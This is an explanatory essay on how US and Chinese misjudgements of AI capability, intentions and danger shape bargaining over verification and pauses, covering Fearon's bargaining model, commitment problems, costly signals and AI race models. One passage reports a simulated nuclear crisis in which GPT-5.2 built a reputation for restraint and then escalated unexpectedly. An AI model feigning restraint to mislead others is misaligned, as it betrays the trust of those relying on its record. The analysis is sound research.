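# Misperception and bargaining over verification of AI capabilities and pauses between rivals

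## What rivals bargain over and what they can misjudge

Rival states that consider limiting their work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have to negotiate with limited knowledge of each other's capabilities and intentions. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. This capability gap matters to almost any agreement the two governments might sign, because it affects how much each would lose by stopping, how soon the one behind could catch up in secret, and how long the other would have to react. Neither government can observe the gap directly, so misperception, a false belief about a rival's capability or intentions, is present in the bargaining from the start.

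The economist Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a state that slows AI development alone exposes itself to a rival that does not. If both slow down, both can gain, since each faces a lower risk of catastrophe and spends less on development without falling behind the other. Gan assumes these gains and does not measure them, and a government that thinks the danger is small may see little to gain. Even a government that sees the gain is tempted to continue in secret while its rival stops.

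### Three objects of bargaining

"An AI agreement" can mean at least three things, and a state gives up something different for each.

In an information exchange, states tell each other about their safety tests, their accidents or what their systems can do. This means giving up secrecy, and also some of their advantage if the facts would help a rival build better systems. A state can also share information in return for a concession. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (named after the International Atomic Energy Agency), the leading state shares technical discoveries, and the lagging state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

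Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In its simplest form, inspectors count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe three possible goals: finding out where the AI chips are, confirming that known chips are not running a large training run, and making sure that the model under evaluation is the real one. A state that agrees to verification has to give others access to its sites, its computing records and perhaps its staff. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for this access has been the main obstacle to arms control in general, because access that proves compliance may also show a rival where the state is weak.

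A pause is an agreed halt or limit on advancing frontier capability, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A treaty may contain a pause or a more lasting limit. In a pause, the leader gives up the chance to widen its lead and the follower gives up the chance to close it, so each will value its sacrifice according to where it believes it stands. Gan takes as a test case Plan A, a detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power and conducts training runs only in audited clusters.

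States can agree on one of these without the others. Under some Cold War treaties, Washington and Moscow limited their missiles without admitting inspectors. They relied on satellites and presumably on spies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). They also bargained over verification separately. In 1988 they jointly tested seismic methods for checking a test-ban treaty that dated from 1974.

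### The vocabulary of a failed deal

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. He found two convincing explanations for why leaders who reason well might still go to war, and both apply to agreements about AI.

One reason rivals may fail to reach a deal is private information, which is something a state knows about itself that its rival cannot observe. A government may know, for example, that one of its laboratories holds a far stronger model than any it has released. Fearon argues that private information can prevent a deal because states have reason to mislead each other, as the side that looks stronger can expect better terms. Without that incentive, they could tell each other what they know.

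Misleading of this kind can hide the bargaining range, the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. If one state prefers any pause of up to eighteen months to no pause, and its rival sees no use in a pause shorter than six months, the range runs from six to eighteen months. Two states can fail to find such a range even when it exists.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it. A state might welcome a pause today and still refuse to sign because it expects its rival to have enough new data centres in two years to gain from resuming. Full knowledge of the present gap between them would not solve this problem. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's answers to advanced AI and treats the commitment problem as the larger source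 of danger.

During a pause, a cautious state fears a breakout, a breach in which its rival secretly or suddenly resumes AI development. For example, a government would be attempting a breakout if it moved chips to an undeclared site and trained a stronger model there. The response window is the time the other state has to respond before the advantage becomes decisive.

Two governments may also find terms they both like and then discover that others have to agree. A veto player is an actor whose consent the parties need to make or keep an agreement, such as the United States Senate, which can refuse its consent to a treaty.

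### Four things a state can misjudge

Most obviously, rivals can misjudge each other's present capability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recounts later analysis which suggested that simply extrapolating known trends would have predicted R1's performance. The accuracy of DeepSeek's reported training cost remained in dispute. The paper also cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. Such errors can change how much risk people accept. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's lack of caution.

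Two rivals that are both six months behind can pose quite different threats if one can catch up faster. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader's published or leaked advances needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. A follower at the same distance with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These numbers are not estimates for any real country, but they show how a government can know the size of the gap and still badly misjudge how long it has to respond.

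Intentions cover what a rival means to do with its AI and whether it means to keep its word. A government cannot inspect a rival's intentions, so it has to infer them from conduct, which is ambiguous. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. On Coe and Vaynman's account, it had nothing to hide but feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders could not distinguish this fear from guilt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a powerful state could try to reassure others by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI systems are meant to follow, but that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. A rival would then have to judge both whether the promise was sincere and whether the training had worked. Even a mistaken suspicion may do harm, since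 *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that some agreements would become unstable if key states merely believed a sudden defection plausible.

The danger of the technology differs from the other three because no party knows how great it is. Anthropic, a leading American developer, has written that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on the question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even those who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. Two governments can be equally wrong about the danger, and in the same direction. Inspections would do little to correct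 that error, but shared research might, as might evidence that only one side has found, such as a test in which a model behaved dangerously.

A state's beliefs about the danger also determine how it values everything else in the bargain. A state that thinks catastrophe is likely will accept a pause on poor terms, while one that thinks it unlikely will treat the same proposal as a rival's attempt to hold it back, and may dismiss the rival's alarm as a bargaining tactic.

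### Why capability is harder to count than missiles

Long-range missiles are large and have few uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that in the 1970s nobody would have confused a civilian launch centre, with its rockets above ground, with missile silos dug into an isolated range. Satellites could count silos, and radar could follow test flights. Estimates still went wrong, as in the supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s, but they were estimates of something that could be counted.

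AI capability has no such number. A trained model is software, and a developer can copy it, hide it or use it internally without announcing that it exists, so a country may have more capable models than the ones it has released. On-site inspection also helps less than it does with nuclear material. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, which distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

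Chips are physical, and Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking them because few firms make them and the supply chain is narrow. But chip counts measure inputs rather than capabilities, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware. Spreading training over many small sites also makes it harder to tell which facilities matter. Developers do not fully understand how computing power turns into performance, and new abilities sometimes surprise them. A state may therefore misjudge its own position, and its declarations can be wrong even when they are honest.

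Dual use also makes verification harder. Vaynman and Volpe compared twenty-four military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology runs through the armed forces and the economy. When observers can't tell the uses apart, a state needs intrusive inspection to catch cheating, but if the technology is also widespread, that inspection exposes a great deal of other information. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", in which almost no arms control agreement has emerged. They expect AI to fall into this zone and call the difficulties insurmountable.

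Baker is more hopeful. He thinks that with enough preparation, especially new methods for checking chips without exposing the data on them, the foreseeable problems would be no larger than those states managed in nuclear arms control. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible for many agreements if political will is strong, although most of the methods they describe need years of development. The disagreement is partly about what an agreement would cover. Vaynman and Volpe consider military uses of AI, which an inspector could hardly recognise without looking inside the system. Baker considers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, which is much easier to detect. A pause on frontier training is closer to Baker's case, at least while frontier training needs that much hardware.

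### Correct beliefs and better outcomes

Proposals for openness between rivals often conflate two questions. The first is whether sharing information corrects what the rivals believe. The second is whether corrected beliefs make an agreement, or safety, more likely.

Fearon gives reason to doubt that sharing information will correct a rival's beliefs. If a state gains by being feared or underrated, and would lose nothing by lying, its rival learns little from its statements. Sharing corrects beliefs when the rival can check the claim, or when a false claim would have harmed the state that made it. Distortion can also come from within the state that is judging its rival. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the office that tracks foreign AI progress kept separate from the people who build AI, because builders who want to go faster have a motive to exaggerate how well the rival is doing.

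Correcting rivals' misperceptions can make them compete either less or harder. Suppose that two states each believe the other is two years behind, and both take their time over safety. If they then exchange test results and learn that they are level, their beliefs become accurate, but both have a new reason to hurry. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds in a formal model that states compete less after learning they are far apart and harder after learning they are close.

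Disclosing capabilities can also make agreement more likely without making the two states safer. Before the exchange, each state expected to win, and no terms would have satisfied both. Once they know they are level, neither can count on winning, so a pause becomes more attractive to both. The disclosure helps if they sign one, but if the talks fail, they are in a tighter race than before. Even a signed pause may be fragile, because in Gan's model a state has less time to respond to a breakout when its rival is equally capable. According to New Books Network's summary, however, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty can also help adversaries reach arms control when it comes from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest.

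### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. They can prove that more information sometimes raises risk, which might seem counterintuitive, but they cannot measure the gap between two real countries.

Historical cases show what governments did when the stakes and the fear were real. The three contexts Coe and Vaynman examine (Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. None of them was about software, and Baker warns that the accounts of nuclear negotiations he used leave out many details. He also thought in 2023 that states would give up less to verify AI than they had in the nuclear case, because they gave AI security a low priority, though he expected that difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing.

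In a game, researchers can hold the danger fixed and change only the competition, which is never possible with historical cases. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development over five or more rounds, and their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk. This is in tension with the idea that a state will ease off when it learns it is far behind, although players in an experiment may not behave like governments with advisers and armies. Simulations that use AI models as players are even further removed from real governments. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a set of simulated nuclear crises, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint and then escalated in a way its opponent did not predict. This shows that a record of restraint can mislead an opponent,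 but not how often human leaders would use one that way.

Real talks, such as the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, are the only direct evidence of what the two governments will accept. The parties also have more reason to shape this evidence than any other, because whatever a delegation says about its country's progress is part of the bargaining. A refusal to admit inspectors would be at least as hard to interpret as Iraq's was.

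## Bargaining theory: how beliefs about relative strength make or block a deal

Fearon used a simple bargaining model to present his two explanations for failed settlements. He wrote about war, not AI, but the model can show how far apart two states' beliefs can be before no pause agreement would satisfy both.

### Fearon's model, restated for a pause

In the model, states A and B dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. A settlement gives A a share x, between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, in the same units as the prize. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a settlement to war if x is above p − cA, and B prefers one if x is below p + cB. Because cA and cB are both positive, p − cA is always lower than p + cB, and the settlements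 between them form the bargaining range.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

This result depends on three assumptions. There is one true probability that A would win, even if the states estimate it differently. Neither state likes gambling for its own sake. The states can divide what they are disputing, though some writers on AI deny this.

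The model applies to a pause if an unrestrained race takes the place of war. Then p is the chance that A wins the race, and cA and cB are each side's losses from racing, including the risk of catastrophe. The share x is the terms of the pause, such as how much computing power each side keeps and how they divide the economic gains from existing systems. This version treats the danger of racing as fixed, whereas in race models the states choose how much safety to give up.

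Each state acts on its own estimate. Let pA be A's estimate of A's chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of the same thing. A will accept any x of at least pA − cA, and B will accept any x of at most pB + cB. A deal exists only if

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

In other words, a deal is possible even if A rates its own chances higher than B does, as long as the gap is no more than the two sides' combined costs of racing. The table works through some hypothetical cases in which A's true chance is 0.7.

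| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost of racing to each | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |

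When A believes 0.8 and B believes 0.5, each state is too confident and no pause satisfies both. Doubling the costs of racing restores a narrow range of pauses both would accept, even though neither state has changed its mind about who is ahead. New evidence that racing is dangerous could have this effect if both governments believed it.

Errors in the other direction make agreement easier. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.8, each overrates its rival, and the range of shares both would accept is twice as wide as it would be with correct beliefs. Correcting both errors would still leave room for a deal, but it could undermine a pause they had already signed. A would have accepted a share of 0.55 when it put its chance at 0.6, but would want a share of at least 0.6 once it learned its true chance.

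The last two rows show that the width of the range depends on how far apart the two estimates are, not on how accurate they are. Two states that both believe 0.4 are badly wrong, but they have as much room for a deal as two that are right. If A's laboratories then make an unannounced advance and A revises its estimate to the correct 0.7, the range disappears because B still believes 0.4.

### Why talk alone does not correct beliefs

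Fearon argues that the wish for better terms stops two overconfident states from simply comparing what they know. It can also make a deal fail when their estimates of p are the same.

Suppose A and B agree that p, A's chance of winning the race, is 0.7, so neither misjudges who is ahead. Racing would cost A 0.1. A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.05 or 0.25, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands a share of 0.75, B will accept whatever its cost. If A demands 0.95, B will accept only if its cost is 0.25. Otherwise they race, which is worth 0.6 to A. The higher demand is worth 0.775 to A on average, more than the certain 0.75, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of a race that both sides wanted to avoid.

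Suppose B announces its cost before A makes a demand. B will claim a cost of 0.05 whether the true figure is 0.05 or 0.25, because A would ask for less if it believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves a general version of this for his model. When announcements carry no penalty and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the risk of war does not change.

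In negotiations over a pause, a government that fears the race has a reason to hide its fear, since a rival that knew of it could hold out for more. The government also gains if its rival becomes frightened, because a frightened rival will settle for less. Its delegation therefore does best by presenting the race as terrible for the other side and tolerable for its own. This gives the rival grounds to discount the delegation's warnings, even if they are sincere.

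A rival learns more from a signal when sending it has drawbacks for the sender. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved false. But a signal of resolve only works if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it, and often what deters that state is a real risk of war.

States also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. According to Fearon, it could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia would not have believed an announcement, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* discusses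 a similar puzzle from the Korean War, when China secretly sent its army into North Korea. Secrecy let China surprise the United Nations forces but did nothing to deter them, whereas an open entry might have persuaded them to stop.

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) points out that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without sacrificing much. An AI developer could likewise let a rival's experts test its best model. Whether the developer's government would allow this depends on what the rival could do with the results.

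Talk also works better when the rivals are not arguing over terms. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two players, each of whom would almost certainly prefer that neither acquire new weapons, but wants them if the other is going to have them. There is a small chance that a player wants them regardless. Under some conditions, this small chance makes an arms race certain. But if the players can talk first, and the chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which they almost never race. Two governments would be in this position if each wanted to stop whenever the other did and cared little about the exact terms. The more they cared about the terms, the more they would resemble the bargainers in Fearon's model.

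### Uncertainty that states create on purpose

The discussion so far has taken private information as given. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, start with two states that have none. Each invests in its military before they bargain, and their investments determine how each would fare if bargaining failed. In a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war.

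Suppose B were certain that A had armed heavily, and always conceded accordingly. A could then secretly arm less, save the money and still collect the concession. B can work this out, so it can't remain certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related result by Andrew Kydd, that states seen as weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms. If AI investment works the same way, information exchanged once would soon be out of date, because each government would have a new reason to build something the other didn't know about.

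A state may also refuse inspection because a rival's doubt about its strength protects it from attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small one that may have developed advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove who never attacks, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks if the small power looks unarmed. Inspections in the model are accurate and cost almost nothing, so any harm they do comes from what they reveal.

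If the small power always lets inspectors in, an opportunist will attack whenever they find no weapons, so the small power has a strong reason to acquire some. If it always refuses inspections, the opportunist's doubt gives it some protection even when it is unarmed, and it has less reason to pay for weapons. The big power can therefore be better off without inspections. It could avoid the problem by promising to leave an unarmed rival alone, but it cannot bind itself to that promise. The drawback of ambiguity is that an opportunist will sometimes attack a small power that turns out to be armed. And if weapons are so expensive that the small power would not buy them even with inspections in place, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

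In this model, an armed state may prefer not to show its weapons, because revealing them can make the big power suspect that its leader would pass them to terrorists, and attack. Silence is therefore not a reliable sign of weakness. The paper gives Iraq as an example of an unarmed state that stayed ambiguous. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but would not remove the doubt abroad because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies. This motive is compatible with the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

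In a negotiation over a pause, the follower would be the small power and harsh terms would take the place of an attack. A follower that expects inspectors to expose its weakness may build up before it admits them. The parallel is loose, though, because AI programmes differ by degree and outsiders may be unsure of the leader's capability too. A state may also have several rivals watching it. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a state facing one adversary that would attack if the state were weak and another that would strike first if the state were becoming strong. He finds that staying ambiguous can be the state's best response to both, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

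### The dispute over mutual optimism

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. In the table, it blocks the deal when A believes 0.8 and B believes 0.5. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational states could not fight for this reason.

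Fey and Ramsay's argument depends on common priors, meaning that the two states would hold the same beliefs if neither had private information. Any difference between their estimates must then come from private information. If B turns down a generous offer, A should wonder what B knows and lower its own estimate, and B should reason about A in the same way. Two states that both knew they were about to fight, and that both were choosing to, could not keep believing that each would gain. Fey and Ramsay prove that no equilibrium contains such a war if both sides know that war is wasteful, war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and both can see it coming just before it starts.

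Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, accept the proof but think it has little bearing on real crises because it leaves out two ways that beliefs lead to fighting. First, a state that is optimistic about its strength will gamble as A did in the earlier example, when it asked for 0.95 because the likely gain was worth the risk of refusal. Second, states use costly signalling, running a risk of war to show that they are serious. When Slantchev and Tarar relax either of two assumptions that they consider implausible, enough optimism does produce war.

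An AI race does not meet Fey and Ramsay's second condition, since a state can keep training without its rival's consent. Their later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), is closer to this case. They examine models in which either side can start a war alone, and find that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Part of the reason is that a state's choice only matters when its rival is willing to settle, and that willingness may suggest that the rival is weak. A government with a modest view of its own chances could therefore decide to race because its rival seemed too eager for a pause.

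The two camps disagree mainly about how much optimism contributes to the explanation. Neither result means that rational states will always reach an agreement. For a pause, Fey and Ramsay's more useful point is that fully rational governments with common priors would find it hard to sustain a large, openly acknowledged difference in estimates. If Washington and Beijing compared their estimates and still disagreed sharply, something other than private information would probably be contributing to the disagreement.

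Fearon names two other sources of disagreement. Leaders may be emotionally committed to a belief, such as that their own soldiers are braver, or the question may be so complicated that analysts with identical information reach different answers. The second seems likely for AI, because capability is hard to measure. Fearon also looked for leaders who took a rival's tough bargaining as evidence that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. Governments may therefore seldom make the inference at the centre of Fey and Ramsay's argument.

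Psychological explanations of misperception do not assume that states are rational. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) for the tendency of states to be too pessimistic about why a rival is arming. A government with this bias could count a rival's data centres correctly and still mistake a defensive programme for preparation to attack. Sharing more data would not necessarily help, because the government might misinterpret that too. Joint analysis by experts from both sides might help more, but a government that distrusts its rival may also distrust the joint analysis.

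### What full information leaves unsolved

Now suppose A and B make none of these errors. They agree that they are equally strong, with p at 0.5, and racing would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. An equal split gives each 0.5, while a race is worth only 0.4. Both also know that A's new data centres will raise its chance of winning to 0.8 in two years. After that, A will want at least 0.7 and could push for as much as 0.9, which leaves B with between 0.1 and 0.3. If most of the prize comes after those two years, B does better by racing now. A would gladly promise to keep the equal split, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger.

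This is the commitment problem that Fearon finds behind preventive war, a war that a state starts in order to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In his version, A's chance of winning rises from p1 to p2 after one period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to each period relative to the one before. B attacks at once if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

The left side increases with how much stronger A will become, and the right side increases with B's cost of war. When states are patient (δ close to 1), the right side is almost zero, so even a costly war can look worthwhile. B may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger.

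Breakout poses a different problem, because either side might gain by moving first. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A moves first and ps its chance if B does. Fearon shows that a settlement can hold without an outside enforcer only if pf − ps is at most the sum of the two sides' costs, cA + cB. This condition has the same form as the one for differing beliefs. If A's chance is 0.85 when it moves first and 0.55 when B does, and each side's cost is 0.1, the difference of 0.3 exceeds the total cost of 0.2, so no pause can hold even though both states know all the numbers. Repeated dealings do not help when one betrayal can permanently eliminate the victim. Fearon doubted that first-move advantages often cause wars on their own. He thought it more likely that they narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

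Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed he would use them to demand more. Chips would raise the same difficulty, because if a pause lets A keep a larger share of the world's computing power, A may later be able to ask for better terms.

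Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, distinguish power shifts that come from economic growth from those that states bring about by investing in arms. In their model, peace prevails when a rival can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive war deters it. When the investment may go undetected, a state is tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and its rival may attack without firm evidence. This kind of deterrence might work for large data centres, which are fairly visible, but better algorithms are much harder to see.

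Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that the commitment problem is particularly severe for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could constrain it. That country would then keep an earlier treaty only if it chose to. Other states might therefore go to war before the leader succeeded, even though they would happily accept its success if it could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone. Delaney expects greater transparency to reduce the risk of war on balance, but warns that a country might learn something about its rival that alarms it further.

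Much of this depends on how likely a decisive advantage is. Delaney puts the chance above 50% if one country develops superintelligence alone. A commenter who had looked into the question put it below 10%, mainly because it would be hard to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Another commenter expected the technology to look like a harmless commercial product for a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely, but they list preventive war among the dangers because merely believing in such an advantage gives nations a motive to attack. A false belief could therefore create the same commitment problem as a true one.

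### A prize that states cannot divide

Emery-Xu and colleagues object to Fearon's framework on the grounds that x may not represent anything if the winner of the race takes everything. The reward for a powerful new technology may be so large, and the shift in power so sudden, that it makes little sense to treat the states as bargaining over shares of a pie.

Fearon had considered prizes of this kind, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. States can compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia families are said to have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars. When states can't do such things, Fearon thinks the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself. Two rivals in AI could also bargain over their chances of winning, for example by agreeing how much computing power each will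 have when a pause ends.

These arrangements only work if the winner keeps its side of the bargain. Powell (2006) argues that prizes states can't divide are a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war. A lottery would settle a dispute over a throne if the loser stood by the result. With advanced AI, the doubt is whether the winner would comply, since it might owe compensation that nobody could make it pay. Powell's argument preserves the bargaining model but doesn't make an agreement easier to reach. But if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that winning would not bring complete domination, the losers would keep some means of making the winner pay.

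### Costly signals of restraint

A state that expects to become much stronger can try to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage. Its conduct today is weak evidence of how it would act with that advantage, because it would face far fewer constraints. Its leaders or their aims could also change, so a sincere promise might not last.

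The paper sorts costly signals by when a state bears the cost and whether it does so regardless of its later actions. Rivals learn little from money that a state spends up front or commits to spending later whatever happens. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the same amount and wait. Public promises work better in principle, since a state suffers for them only if it breaks them. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage could stop caring about its reputation abroad.

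Deposits that a state loses if it breaks its word are more promising. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. The paper finds several difficulties. If the deposit has an end date, an aggressive state can wait for it. A deposit that is enormous today might be trivial to a country once advanced AI has made it far richer, and a country with overwhelming power might simply take its chips back.

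Other measures in the paper include giving Congress more say over the first use of force, tightening oversight of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, and building weapons that can only fire in response to an attack. Some of these could backfire, because rivals might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

Uncertainty can make reassurance easier. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. It then needs much less reassurance than an adversary that is sure of all three, and even a modest signal may persuade it not to attack. Better information about American progress could remove that doubt and increase the reassurance it needs.

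A pause requires a smaller promise than restraint after a victory, because it is meant to keep either side from winning. While the pause holds, there is less to gain from cheating, and chips deposited abroad keep more of their value. The chips might therefore be a more credible guarantee for a pause than for restraint after a victory. The host country would still have to detect a breakout before it succeeded.

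## Race models: when knowing the rival's capability makes a race safer

In a race model, a state decides how much safety to give up for speed based on how strong it thinks it is and how strong it thinks its rival is. Race models can therefore help answer whether two states without an agreement will race more carefully or more recklessly once they know each other's capabilities, a question that bargaining models leave open.

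### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later work on information in AI races builds on it. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

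Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The higher the maximum μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution can make up the largest possible gap in capability if μ is 1, but only a third of it if μ is 3.

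Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For each condition, they find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The race is safest when the teams know no one's capability. At maximum enmity, it is most dangerous when they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information.

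Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that more information means more danger, but their detailed results don't always support this. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams race more safely if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. The original model therefore gives no general argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

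### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. As before, each state i has a capability xᵢ between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level sᵢ. Its performance is kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ, and its chance of beating its rival j is

Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

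Decisiveness, m, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever either of them does.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write enmity as η. State i's expected payoff is

sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

Cutting safety makes a state more likely to win, but it also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. How much safety a state cuts depends on how much the extra speed improves its chance of winning, which depends on the race's decisiveness.

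The simplest case is a race between two states that know they are exactly level. Each then chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that number is above 1. The paper does not print this formula, but it follows from the equations above. With an enmity of 0.9, each state chooses 0.74 if m is 3, 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.22 if m is 10. Both states cut safety by the same amount as m rises, so each still wins half the time, but the risk of disaster rises from 26% when m is 3 to 78% when m is 10.

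Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching through many ideas without knowing which will work, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one or the remaining steps are clear. They admit decisiveness is hard to measure and suggest looking at how confident governments and scientists sound about future progress.

### What the states know

The model's main results are in five propositions. The first covers the case where neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Because nothing distinguishes the two states, both choose the same level of safety. They choose less safety when enmity is high, and more when luck plays a larger part or capabilities vary more widely.

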